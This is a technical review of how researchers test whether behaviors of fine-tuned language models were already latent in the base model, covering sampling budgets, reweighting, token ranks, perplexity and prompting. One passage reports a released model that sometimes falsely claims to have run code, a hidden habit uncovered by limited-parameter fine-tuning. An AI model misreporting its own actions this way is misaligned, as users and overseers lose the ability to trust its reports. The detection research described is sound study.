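# Methods for testing whether a fine-tuned behavior was latent in the base model

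## What it means for a behavior to be latent in a base model

Developers first train a large language model to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text, which produces the base model. They then fine-tune it on far less data until it answers questions, follows instructions or works through problems step by step. The fine-tuned model often behaves in ways that nobody had seen from the base model, and researchers disagree about where such behavior comes from. Fine-tuning may have drawn out something the base model could already do (elicitation) or built something it could not do (creation). A behavior is latent if the base model already had it in some form without normally showing it, and the main difficulty is deciding what counts as having it "in some form".

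In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out that people with few resources may be able to bring out a latent capability with a little data and computing power, whereas the barrier is higher and more predictable for a capability that training has to teach. They also note that a model with a latent capability and a model without it may both score zero when simply asked to perform the task.

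### The stages of training

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model processes text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and each training step adjusts its parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The text is mostly web pages, along with books, academic papers, computer code and some machine-written material. Many developers finish with a shorter period of training on a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset, which they call midtraining. A base model is one that has gone through pretraining but has not been trained to act as an assistant or reasoner. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) stress in *Position* that pretraining rewards likely continuations, and that the correct answer is only sometimes the likely one.

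Everything after pretraining is post-training, and each step of it is usually called fine-tuning. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to reproduce the responses. They compute the loss as in pretraining, except that only the response tokens count and special markers separate the user's turn from the assistant's. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and trains the model to make the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one.

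Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on its own responses, so it needs no example answers. A reward function scores each response (for example, 1 if the final answer to a math problem is right and 0 otherwise), and training makes the high-scoring responses more likely. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) traces the newer algorithms back to this rule. Distillation is fine-tuning on outputs that a stronger model wrote. It usually looks just like SFT, but the examples can contain things the student model would never have come up with.

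Olmo 3 is a family of models whose developers publish the data and intermediate versions as well as the final models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch et al., 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, midtraining on 100 billion, and a further stage for long documents, followed by SFT, DPO and RL for the version that reasons at length. For the larger model, the base stages took much longer than post-training, about 47 days compared with about 9.

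### Why "could the base model do it?" has no yes-or-no answer

If a behavior counts as latent whenever the base model can produce it, then every behavior is latent, because the model gives every string of tokens a nonzero probability. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total. The exponential of a finite number is never zero, so every token gets some probability. The probability of a whole string is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it isn't zero either, and in this sense any base model can write any proof.

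A response can have a nonzero probability under the base model and still be too unlikely to appear in practice. If one particular answer is 200 tokens long and the model gives each token a probability of one half, that answer appears about once in 10^60 attempts. There are usually many ways to write a correct answer, so the useful quantity is the total probability of all responses that would pass. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, call a question accessible to a model when this total, s, exceeds a chosen threshold. They compute s under stated sampling settings, which matter because many samplers discard unlikely tokens and so reduce a tiny probability to zero.

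If a model shows a behavior with probability s in each independent sample, the chance of seeing it at least once in n samples is 1 − (1 − s)^n. If s is one in a thousand, 100 samples reveal the behavior about 10 percent of the time, and 3,000 samples reveal it about 95 percent of the time. Failure to see the behavior is harder to interpret. Wu and colleagues calculate that after 8,192 samples without a success, one can say with 95 percent confidence only that s is below roughly one in 2,700. No finite number of samples can distinguish a very small probability from zero, as Qu (2026) also points out in *Primitives and Paths*. So every test of whether a base model "could" do something needs a stated number of samples, and the result means little without it.

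### Accessible support

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, define a model's accessible support as the set of behaviors it can practically produce under finite budgets for sampling, search and training. In their terms, post-training elicits a behavior if the base model could already produce it within a stated budget and post-training makes it reliable. Post-training creates a behavior if the base model could not produce it within that budget and post-training makes it reachable.

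Whether a behavior counts as latent can depend on how many samples are drawn. A behavior that appears once in 100,000 samples will probably not show up in 1,000, but almost certainly will in a million. Li and Liu accept this and offer accessible support as a diagnostic idea with no single correct measure. It is relative to a base model, a sampling method, a scoring method and an amount of computing.

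Under these definitions, the training method alone also doesn't determine whether a behavior was latent. Li and Liu reject the popular shorthand that SFT merely imitates while RL discovers, because the name of the method doesn't specify where the candidate behaviors came from. SFT on solutions from a stronger model can introduce behavior the base model would practically never produce, while RL that stays close to the base model may only make some of its existing responses more common.

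### How much reweighting alone can do

It is tempting to think that a dramatic change in behavior must be a case of creation. A short piece of mathematics shows why this is wrong. Many RL runs reward good responses while penalizing the model for drifting away from its starting point. For a prompt x, write p₀(y|x) for the base model's probability of response y, q(y|x) for the trained model's probability, and R(x,y) for the reward. The training looks for the q that maximizes

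average reward − β · KL(q ‖ p₀)

where the KL divergence measures how far q has moved from p₀ (it is zero when the two are identical) and β sets the price of moving. If one varies q, subject to the rule that probabilities add up to one, the best solution satisfies log(q/p₀) = R/β + a constant. In other words:

q(y|x) ∝ p₀(y|x) · exp(R(x,y)/β)

The trained model is the base model with each response's probability multiplied by a factor that depends only on its reward, then rescaled so that everything sums to one. For two rival responses a and b the rescaling cancels:

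q(a)/q(b) = p₀(a)/p₀(b) · exp((R(a) − R(b))/β)

Now suppose a is 1,000 times rarer than b in the base model. The two become equally likely when the exponential equals 1,000, which means the reward advantage divided by β is ln 1000, or about 6.9. Say a earns a reward of 1, b earns 0, and, for simplicity, these are the only two responses. With β at 0.2, the odds of a improve 148-fold, and its share rises from 0.1 percent to about 13 percent. With β at 0.145, the split is about even. With β at 0.1, the odds improve about 22,000-fold, and a makes up 96 percent of responses. Someone who looked only at the most common response would see no change until β fell below about 0.145, and then what looked like a completely different model, even though training had only changed the proportions of responses the base model already gave. Wu and colleagues show that if every correct response earns the same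 reward, they all become more likely by the same factor, so their proportions relative to one another don't change.

The formula describes the ideal endpoint of training, as if the procedure could weigh every possible response, while an actual RL run learns only from responses the model writes. The formula implies that a reward advantage of about 138β would make the earlier answer, which turns up once in 10^60 attempts, as likely as a common rival. But no run would ever sample that answer, so it would never receive the reward.

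The definitions can also conflict. Reweighting can raise a behavior's probability from just too low to appear within a sampling budget to well above that threshold. The mechanism is amplification of something in the base model's tail, but under the budget definition it counts as creation because the behavior was out of reach before. Li and Liu go by whether the behavior was practically reachable before training, so classifying it requires measuring the base model as well as knowing the formula.

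### Four regimes

Li and Liu picture the base model's outputs as a landscape with high-probability basins, thin tails, and barriers that ordinary sampling rarely crosses. They divide post-training into four regimes according to where the target behavior lies in this landscape.

Demonstration-covered elicitation is the easy case, in which the base model already produces the behavior under ordinary sampling and the training examples cover it well. Much of what people notice in a chat assistant, such as its tone and the format of its answers, can belong here. SFT and preference training then tend to produce similar results, because both make an existing behavior more consistent.

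In tail reweighting, the behavior is rare but still within the budget. It doesn't appear in the model's most likely answer, but a checker can find it among many samples. The ln 1000 example describes this regime, which Li and Liu consider the easiest to mistake for creation because benchmark scores can jump. Tail reweighting also makes some comparisons between methods unfair. If RL beats SFT on ordinary human-written examples, the advantage may come from the checker that found the rare successes. It would be fairer to compare RL with SFT on those same successes.

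Barrier-crossing discovery covers behaviors that need a long run of unlikely steps. If a solution has ten steps and the base model gets each one right one time in ten, sampling whole solutions succeeds about once in ten billion attempts. If a checker can confirm each step before the model goes on to the next, the model needs about ten tries per step on average, or about a hundred in all. The base model's probabilities are the same in both cases. Only the process that generates and keeps partial solutions has changed. Search, rewards for intermediate steps, software tools and interaction with an environment can all change the process in this way. Li and Liu grant that RL can create capabilities like this, but they credit the whole system rather than the reward alone.

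In the last regime, the unsupported one, the base model gives the behavior zero probability. RL then has no instances of the behavior to reinforce, and SFT can teach it only with examples from an outside source. Li and Liu describe this regime as a limiting case, which it must be, since a softmax never reaches zero. In practice, "unsupported" means the behavior is so improbable that no feasible amount of sampling would find it. The term is also relative to the current model and training process, so a behavior may stop being unsupported with more pretraining, new data or a different architecture.

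The distinction between a tail and a barrier is less sharp than the names suggest, since a ten-step solution is also a very improbable string. It is most useful for deciding what would help. Drawing more samples helps with a tail but is too slow to be practical with a barrier, where changing how the model searches may help a great deal.

### Training as a budget

Besides sampling, the budgets in the definition include the training needed to produce the behavior, which Donoway and colleagues measure in bits. Before each update, they record how many bits the current model would need to encode the right answer to the next training example (the more surprising the answer, the more bits). They add these up over one pass through the data and subtract the bits the finished model would need for the same number of fresh examples. The difference, called the excess description length, estimates how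 much reusable information the training has put into the model. On their account, elicitation takes few bits relative to the improvement, while teaching takes many. They report that small add-on sets of trainable parameters start to fall behind full fine-tuning at around 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter when the capability is latent, and at 1 bit or more when training must teach it. This method doesn't require observing a rare output, but it depends on the training algorithm, and so far the theory covers only supervised fine-tuning.

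A cruder version limits the number of parameters that training may change. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, tried this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model that sometimes claims to have run code it never ran. Ordinary test prompts showed no sign of this habit, and only a large automated search had found prompts that set it off. The same search had found no prompts that made the model lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. Kane and colleagues fine-tuned the model on blatant examples of each behavior while updating 5 percent of the adapter, a small set of extra trainable weights. The fabricated code runs reached 64 percent of the level that training the whole adapter produced, and the other two behaviors stayed at zero. With the whole adapter in play, the difference disappeared. A large enough training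 budget will install nearly anything, just as a large enough number of samples will eventually turn up nearly anything, and in both cases the test stops discriminating. (The model in this experiment was a released assistant, so the hidden habit was latent in a model that had already been through post-training.)

### Four senses of "latent"

So far "latent" has mostly meant that an output is rare. Researchers use the word in at least three other senses, and a behavior can be latent in one sense but not in another.

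A behavior can be latent as a **rare output**, meaning that the base model already produces it occasionally. For example, the model may give a correct solution now and then among many wrong ones, and fine-tuning could make correct solutions common. Two kinds of test address this sense. One computes the probability that the base model assigns to the fine-tuned model's outputs. The other draws many samples from the base model to see whether any succeed (pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k tries).

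A behavior can be latent in the sense that the base model is already capable of it and only needs a suitable prompt to produce it. Base models are very sensitive to prompts because they continue documents. Chan and colleagues give the example of a textbook that shows a question, then a wrong answer, then an explanation of the mistake. A base model that continues a quiz question in this way gives a wrong answer even if it could give the right one, so its failure is weak evidence that it lacks the ability. A few-shot prompt, which puts several worked examples before the question, tests for this kind of latent behavior.

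However, a prompt can also teach the model new behavior. *Eliciting Fine-Tuned Transformer Capabilities via Inference-Time Techniques* (2025) proves that a base model can approximate its fine-tuned version through prompting alone, under idealized conditions that include unlimited computing power and access to the fine-tuning data. When the prompt contains all the training data, it is hard to say how much of the resulting behavior came from the base model.

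A behavior can be latent in the sense that the base model represents the information the behavior needs but doesn't use it in its output. For example, a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, may differ between true and false statements even when its output repeats a popular falsehood. One well-known method looks for this difference using only logical consistency, since a statement and its negation can't both be true. Sampling the model's output would miss such a representation, so researchers look for it with linear probes, which read a property off the activations, and with steering vectors, which they add to the activations to see whether behavior changes. They can also compare a model's internals before and after fine-tuning.

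**Separate components never combined.** A base model may have every skill a behavior requires but never combine them, which leaves open whether the behavior counts as latent. Qu distinguishes whether the model ever produces complete solutions from whether it can perform each required skill when it doesn't have to combine them. A base model may score high on the component skills and zero on complete solutions. Controlled training experiments suit this sense best, because the researcher decides which skills the model learns beforehand and which combinations it never sees.

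Papers don't always specify which sense of "latent" they mean. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), for instance, uses the word both for capabilities that appear when a base model gets many attempts and for knowledge that researchers find through logical consistency. Both uses are reasonable, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other. A probe may find a concept in the activations even if the model would never act on it, so a thousand failed samples don't show that the concept is absent.

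### Which checkpoint counts as the base?

All these tests compare a fine-tuned model with "the base model", but it is less obvious than it used to be which model that is. A few years ago, pretraining used text from the web and post-training used conversations, so a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from between the two was a natural reference point. Developers have since moved a good deal of post-training material into the earlier stages.

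Ettinger and colleagues report that they included instruction data and reasoning traces in Olmo 3's midtraining to prepare it for post-training. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a midtraining corpus made up entirely of examples in which an assistant's response contains a tagged stretch of reasoning. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes a midtraining mix with about 39 billion tokens from more than a million recorded AI agent sessions. The sessions are in a chat format, and the model is trained only on the assistant's side. A model trained in these ways still counts as a base model because it has not yet been post-trained. But if it behaves like an assistant when prompted, or slips into the Assistant character that post-training is supposed to shape, we learn little about what ordinary text prediction produces.

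*It's All Training* (2026) trains small models on a synthetic corpus that already contains instructions, answers and reasoning, with no SFT or RL afterwards, so there is no pre-fine-tuning version to compare them with. Two comparison models trained on web-derived text could not produce valid multiple-choice answers until they had separate post-training. According to the paper, laboratories now add reasoning traces from other models, such as DeepSeek's R1, to their pretraining data, which amounts to distillation. A reasoning style that looks latent in such a base model may have been copied from another model's post-training.

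Often the right checkpoint isn't available. Ettinger and colleagues note that Qwen 3 32B, a popular open model, has no released base version. They also warn that most RL studies start from models with undisclosed training data, which may include the test questions the studies use. Some studies start from models that have already been post-trained. The main comparison in Wu and colleagues begins with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that had already learned from R1's outputs, and another begins with an OLMo model that had already gone through DPO. Most of their evidence that models lose access to more problems than they gain through RL therefore concerns RL on top of earlier post-training. They also applied RL directly to a base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with mixed results. With 256 samples per question, the model lost more problems than it gained on four of six math benchmarks and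 gained more than it lost on the other two.

In another experiment, the starting point made a clearer difference. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, trained a one-billion-parameter model from scratch, saved checkpoints along the way, and applied RL to them either directly or after SFT. On grade-school math problems, RL after SFT raised the success rate on a single attempt but lowered the chance of at least one success in 32, as if the model were narrowing to what it could already do. RL applied directly to the same pretraining checkpoint raised both, so the starting point seemed to affect whether RL widened or narrowed the range of problems the model could solve. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, direct RL raised single-attempt accuracy from about 2 percent to about 18 percent, although some runs at that stage failed to improve. The experiment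 covered one small model and one kind of task, and direct RL did less well on harder problems.

Anyone who claims that a behavior was latent needs to name the checkpoint and the budget, and ideally describe the training data up to that point. Olmo 3 is useful for this because its makers release the checkpoints from every stage. A researcher who finds a behavior in the finished base model can run the same test on the checkpoint from before midtraining to see whether the behavior was already there.

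## Scoring the fine-tuned model's outputs with the base model

A language model can assign a probability to text it did not write, so researchers can take a fine-tuned model's response and calculate how likely the base model was to write it. The test takes little compute, because the base model doesn't have to generate anything, and can measure the probability of responses far too rare to appear in any practical number of samples.

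The researcher starts by having the fine-tuned model answer a set of prompts, either by sampling or by always taking the most probable token (greedy decoding). The base model then receives each prompt with the response attached. For each token of the response, the researcher records its probability given everything before it, and its rank in the base model's list of candidates, where rank 1 is the base model's own favorite. Perplexity condenses the probabilities into one number for the whole response. For a response y of T tokens to a prompt x, with p₀ for the base model's probabilities, it is

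PPL(y|x) = exp( −(1/T) · Σₜ log p₀(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) )

Perplexity is 1 if the base model gives every token a probability of 1, and 2 if it gives every token a probability of one half. A perplexity of 3 is hard to interpret on its own, so researchers usually score some of the base model's own responses for comparison.

### Token ranks after assistant training

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) introduced this use of token ranks to study how turning a base model into a chat assistant changes it. Lin and colleagues studied three pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters: Llama-2 and its official chat version, Llama-2 and Vicuna (an SFT model built on it), and Mistral and its SFT version. Each fine-tuned model answered 1,000 instructions by greedy decoding, and the researchers looked up the rank of each token in the base model's predictions.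 They called a position unshifted if the base model ranked the token first, marginal if it ranked the token second or third, and shifted if it ranked the token lower.

For Llama-2 and its chat version, 77.7 percent of positions were unshifted and 14.5 percent were marginal, which leaves 7.8 percent shifted. Lin and colleagues gave a slightly lower shifted share, 5 to 7 percent, across the three pairs. The shifted tokens were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank", "However" and "Here", along with words that introduce refusals and warnings, such as "sorry" and "cannot". In an answer about the Chihuahua, the breed's name and most of the facts about its size were at unshifted positions. The differences were largest at the start of a response and faded quickly. Lin and colleagues concluded that assistant training mainly teaches a style and that the knowledge comes from pretraining. They then tried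 to get the same style from a base model with a prompt alone.

A small share of shifted positions can still make a large difference. A response that begins "Sorry" may go on to do the opposite of one that begins "Sure", and the whole difference could come from that one position. Ranks are also a crude measure, because "marginal" covers both a second-ranked token with a probability of 0.4 and one with a probability of 0.001, where the first-ranked token has nearly all the probability.

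Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024), in *Nudging*, tested how much the few shifted tokens matter by supplying them and letting the base model write the rest. They first repeated the rank analysis on larger models from the Llama-2, Gemma-2 and OLMo families and found that base models tend to be unsure where assistant training changes the choice of token. Positions where the base model's most likely token had a probability below 0.5 made up 11 percent of all positions but included over 80 percent of the shifted ones. So they let a large base model write until its confidence dropped below a threshold, had a small assistant model supply the next word, and then let the base model continue.

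On average over 11 benchmarks, the Llama-2 base model with 70 billion parameters scored 33.8 percent alone and 57.9 percent when the 7-billion-parameter chat model supplied some of the words. The 70-billion-parameter chat model scored 56.7 percent. The small helper model usually contributed about a tenth of the tokens. Using a larger base model improved the results a great deal, while using a larger helper hardly improved them, as expected if most of the ability lies in the base model. The clearest case was a puzzle in which the model must join the last letters of several words. The Gemma-2 base model solved 6.7 percent of these puzzles and its small helper 4.7 percent, but together they solved 86 percent. Fei and colleagues leave open how far the method extends to complex instructions or to post-training that targets mathematics and coding.

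### Token ranks after reinforcement learning

Since then, several groups have run similar tests on models trained with RL on problems with checkable answers. *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang et al., 2026) compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two RL-trained versions of it, one trained with a recipe called SimpleRL and the other with DAPO, a less restrictive recipe. It measured how much the base and RL models' next-token distributions differed at each position of the RL model's responses to problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult high-school mathematics competition. The difference was close to zero at over 98 percent of positions for SimpleRL and over 83 percent for DAPO. Even at positions where the distributions clearly differed, the RL model's most likely token was among the base model's top three more than 90 percent of the time for SimpleRL and more than 80 percent for DAPO. For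 DAPO, the base model assigned a probability below 0.01 to only about 5 percent of the RL model's most likely tokens at these positions.

Meng and colleagues also swapped tokens between the models. Inserting about 38 of the SimpleRL model's tokens into each base-model response, under 4 percent of the text, raised accuracy from about 8 percent to the RL model's 25 percent. Inserting about 29 base-model tokens into each SimpleRL response lowered accuracy back to about 8 percent. The stronger DAPO model reached about 44 percent, and the base model needed around 280 inserted tokens per response to match it.

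Lin and colleagues found mostly stylistic shifts, but RL on mathematics seems to change different kinds of tokens. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 120 AIME problems. The base model's most likely token differed from the RL-trained version's at about 4 percent of positions. Using the RL model's token at those positions raised the base model's accuracy from 10.0 to 18.4 percent, compared with 19.3 percent for the RL model. In the successful responses to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts, three quarters of the tokens taken from the RL model were ordinary content words. Only about 2 percent were words such as "Wait", which people often associate with reasoning models. When Zhang and colleagues inserted "Wait" into the base model's text by a fixed rule, accuracy fell below 5 percent, so knowing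 which words RL makes more common is evidently not enough to reproduce its effect.

SFT on a stronger model's solutions changes far more positions than RL does. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics questions with RL and with SFT. Tokens moved by an average of 0.98 places in the base model's ranking after RL, and by 10.6 after SFT on a larger model's solutions. On one word problem, 15 tokens shifted after RL and 390 after SFT that taught the larger model's long reasoning style, although longer responses have more positions that can shift. This is consistent with the idea that outside examples can introduce things the base model would not write. But many of the 390 tokens were words like "Hmm" and "Alternatively", and a rank test can't show whether the model picked up a new ability or only the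 larger model's style.

### Perplexity and what the average hides

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, applied perplexity to the same question. For each of two randomly chosen problems from the 2024 AIME, they sampled 16 responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Base, 16 from its RL-trained version and 8 from OpenAI's reasoning model o1. The RL model's responses had perplexities under the base model in the lower part of the range of the base model's own responses, so they were at least as predictable to the base model as many of its own. Yue and colleagues concluded that the RL model's reasoning paths were already in the base model's distribution.

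Two problems are very little evidence for a claim about reasoning in general, and Yue and colleagues rest much of their case on a separate experiment with repeated sampling. Testing more problems would not change the fact that perplexity is an average over tokens, so it can be low even when the base model assigns a very low probability to the one token that matters.

Perplexity can hide a single token that the base model would almost never produce. If the base model gives every token in a 300-token answer a probability of 0.9, the answer's perplexity is 1/0.9, or 1.11. Lowering one token's probability to one in a million makes the answer 900,000 times less likely but raises perplexity only to 1.16, which would be hard to notice on a plot. If the solution depends on that token, the base model will practically never write this answer, even though the other 299 tokens are each likely. In a 3,000-token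 answer, the same change raises perplexity even less, from 1.111 to 1.116. The share of unshifted positions can also hide such a token, because one improbable token in 300 can leave 99.7 percent of positions unshifted.

*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for a broad class of transformers, if a model predicts some sequence accurately and confidently, there is another sequence that has very low perplexity but that the model predicts incorrectly.

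The probability of a whole string can be tiny even when the base model is very likely to give an acceptable answer, so it isn't a better measure than the per-token average. If every token in an ordinary 300-token answer has probability 0.9, the string has probability 0.9^300, or about 2 in 10^14, while the total probability of all acceptable answers could be close to 1.

Suppose another 300-token answer has a probability of about 0.86 at every token. It has the same perplexity, 1.16, and the same string probability as the answer with the one-in-a-million token, so neither measure can distinguish the two. But the behavior in the new answer may be common, because the model may have many ways of saying the same thing. The behavior in the other answer appears at most about once in a million attempts if every way of producing it requires the unlikely token.

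Long tasks make the problem worse. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that work in a command line over many turns. Under the base model, the RL-trained agent's individual actions had an average negative log-likelihood only slightly higher than the base model's own actions (12.20 against 10.25). But when the log ratio of the RL model's probability to the base model's was summed over a whole successful run by the RL-trained agent, it reached about 228, which makes such a run roughly 10^99 times more likely under the RL model. The sum was 26 for the base model's own successful runs.

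Zhu and colleagues suggest that this is how RL can train an agent to outperform the base model, even when the base model gets many attempts and every individual action is plausible under it. That may be right, but a factor of 10^99 for one exact run does not make success 10^99 times more likely. The total also includes the agent's written reasoning, which the action scores leave out, so part of it may come from phrasing. If training had only multiplied each run's probability according to its reward, as in the reweighting formula, the ratio would be the same for every equally successful run at a given task. On any task that the base model sometimes completes, most of a factor like 10^99 must come from training raising the probability of some successful runs more than others.

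### The prefix problem

The base model scores each token given everything the fine-tuned model wrote before it, and that text may itself prompt the behavior. If a response begins "Let me check each case separately", the base model will assign high probability to next lines that check each case, even though it might never have produced that opening itself. Lin and colleagues observed that a base model given "Thank you for asking! The" can go on to answer the question fluently. They reasonably took this as evidence that the base model already has the knowledge, but it doesn't show that the base model would have begun to answer without those opening words.

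Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, separate the two parts. If a response consists of an opening c and a continuation y, then

p₀(c, y | x) = p₀(c | x) · p₀(y | x, c)

The probability of the whole string is the probability of the opening multiplied by the probability of the continuation given that opening, so it isn't distorted by the opening. Averages and counts of unshifted positions are distorted, because the opening may be two tokens long and the continuation thousands.

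Wang and colleagues compared Olmo-3-7B, a base model, with a version trained by RL and found that the two models' predictions differed most at the first two tokens and stayed close afterward. RL had raised the probability of one opening, a period and a blank line followed by "Okay", from 0.14 to 0.65. When they supplied that opening and let the unchanged base model write the rest, its accuracy on a set of 500 mathematics problems rose from 42 to 78 percent, compared with 75 percent for the RL model. The behavior was latent by almost any standard in this case, because the base model already gave the opening a probability of 0.14.

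They then deliberately made the opening rare by repeating part of the midtraining with every "okay" in the data changed to "chicken". This cut the probability of "Okay" at that point in the response from 0.15 to about 5 in 10 million. The retrained model would practically never open that way, yet it still reasoned when they supplied the word. Like the one-in-a-million token in the arithmetic above, such a rare token has little effect on perplexity, raising it by only about 0.2 percent in a response of 6,700 tokens, the average length after this cue in the released model. The retrained model also reasoned about equally well after "Chicken", so scoring only responses that begin with "Okay" would have missed another opening that leads to the same behavior.

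Openings don't always explain this much. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, starting the base model with "Alright" recovered 35 percent of the gain from RL, and the tokens borrowed later in the response accounted for most of the rest. Each of those tokens also acted as a prefix, changing what the base model wrote next. As a result, the mixed responses averaged 6,217 tokens, nearly twice the length of the base model's own, even though the base model wrote 96 percent of the text. The 96 percent therefore doesn't measure how much of the behavior the base model already had.

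### What the scores can support

A high likelihood is strong evidence of latency only if it holds at every step that matters, including the first few tokens. In that case, the base model could have started the behavior from the prompt alone and carried it through, so the behavior was latent as a rare or common output. If the average is high but the opening or a few later choices are very improbable, the scores support only the weaker claim that the base model can continue the behavior once something else has started it, which is closer to being latent under a suitable prompt.

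A low likelihood shows that the base model was unlikely to write this particular response. It doesn't show that the behavior was absent, because the base model may do the same thing with different wording, formatting or order. This problem matters most after SFT on another model's outputs, whose whole style can be unfamiliar to the base model. A behavior that the base model represents internally but never expresses will also score low.

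The simplest partial remedy for some of these weaknesses is to report the lowest token probabilities alongside the perplexity. In the 300-token example, the lowest probability falls from 0.9 to one in a million, which is easy to notice. But an odd synonym or an unfamiliar formatting mark can score equally low, so a low probability doesn't show that the token matters. A direct test is to let the base model continue from just before that token. If the model reaches the same result with different wording or steps, it didn't need the token.

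A more selective approach scores only the tokens that determine the behavior. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) applies this idea to language benchmarks, using pairs of nearly identical prompts to check whether a change in perplexity comes from the words that carry the contrast or from elsewhere. For RL-trained models, *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) subtracts the base model's log-probability for each token from the RL model's to find the decisive tokens. Swapping in tokens chosen by this difference recovered the RL model's accuracy with fewer replacements than choosing them by the model's uncertainty or by the overall distance between the two distributions. Researchers can then check how probable each decisive token was in the base model, but they still have to multiply these probabilities to estimate how often it would produce the whole solution.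 If a solution needed 38 particular choices and the base model made each with probability 0.3, it would make all of them about once in 10^20 attempts.

If the answer is a single word, researchers may be able to list every response that shows the behavior and add up the base model's probabilities for them. For longer answers, they can estimate this sum using samples from the fine-tuned model. They give each sampled response y to the prompt x a weight of p₀(y|x)/q(y|x) if it shows the behavior and zero if it doesn't, where p₀ is the base model's probability and q is the fine-tuned model's, and then average the weights. For example, if every sampled response shows the behavior and every weight is about one in a thousand, the base model shows the behavior about once in a thousand attempts.

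This method, called importance sampling, can detect behaviors too rare to find by sampling the base model directly, but it works best with short responses. Over a long response, the weights can differ by many orders of magnitude, so a handful of samples determines the estimate, which will usually be too low. The method also misses any form of the behavior that the fine-tuned model no longer produces. When responses run to thousands of tokens, sampling them from the base model and counting how many show the behavior is usually more reliable.

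## Reproducing the behavior with a prompt

A base model may fail to show a behavior only because nothing in its prompt calls for it. To test for this, researchers put instructions, a few worked examples, or both before each test question, without changing the model's weights, and compare the base model's responses with the fine-tuned model's. If the responses match, the behavior didn't require changing the weights. A match is weaker evidence that the behavior was latent, since the prompt may have taught it.

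### Prompting a base model to act as an assistant

Askell and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, wrote a prompt of fourteen conversations between a person and an assistant that was always polite, helpful and accurate. They gave it to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The prompted models produced less toxic text, and the larger ones did better on about 200 test items covering helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The harmlessness scores rose even though none of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a harmful request.

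They also used a method they called context distillation, which fine-tunes a model to reproduce, without the prompt, the probabilities that the original model gave with it. On many of their tests, the resulting models did about as well as the prompted ones. The origin of the fine-tuned behavior is unusually clear here because the models were trained to match the original model's own predictions under a prompt.

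Lin and colleagues followed up their finding that assistant training mostly shifts stylistic tokens with a much shorter prompt, URIAL, which is 1,011 tokens long. It describes a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, then gives three questions with example answers. The questions ask about renewable energy, how a detective can get a confession without violating a suspect's rights, and the best way to torture a friend who stole money. The answers first engage with the question, list numbered points where that makes sense, and end with a short summary. The answer about torture comforts the user, explains the ethical problem and suggests better options.

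"The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs" tests the URIAL prompt on the base versions of Mistral-7B and two sizes of Llama-2, using 1,000 instructions. GPT-4 rated the answers to 800 ordinary instructions from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT rated the answers to 200 malicious ones on safety. Mistral with URIAL averaged 4.63, against 4.44 for its SFT version, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 averaged 4.74, against 4.67 for the official chat model. The 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 averaged 4.33, against 4.47 for its chat version. That base model scored only 2.90 with a bare question-and-answer template and 3.18 with plainly written examples, so the wording of the prompt mattered a great deal. Several of the ratings, such as engagement, reward the style that URIAL's examples demonstrate, so the results are better evidence about style than about ability.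 The open models, with or without URIAL, stayed well behind GPT-4 on coding and mathematics.

### Where the prompt falls short

In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tested URIAL on nine base models with MT-Bench, a benchmark of two-turn conversations scored from 1 to 10. Each model's official fine-tuned version had a higher average score than the base model with URIAL, though sometimes only slightly. The gap was largest for GPT-4, whose base model averaged 6.50 with URIAL, compared with 8.99 for the released model.

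Much of the difference came from the second turn, where GPT-4's base model scored 5.04 and the released model 9.03. URIAL contains no follow-up questions, so the base model's low score could be due to the prompt. When Zhao and colleagues extended the three examples to two turns each, the second-turn score of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 5.31 to 6.44, still below the fine-tuned model's 7.73.

They also found that some of URIAL's apparent success came from Lin and colleagues' use of greedy decoding with a repetition penalty. With these settings, the base version of Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first turn with no examples and 7.00 with URIAL, so this model needed no demonstrations for most of the behavior.

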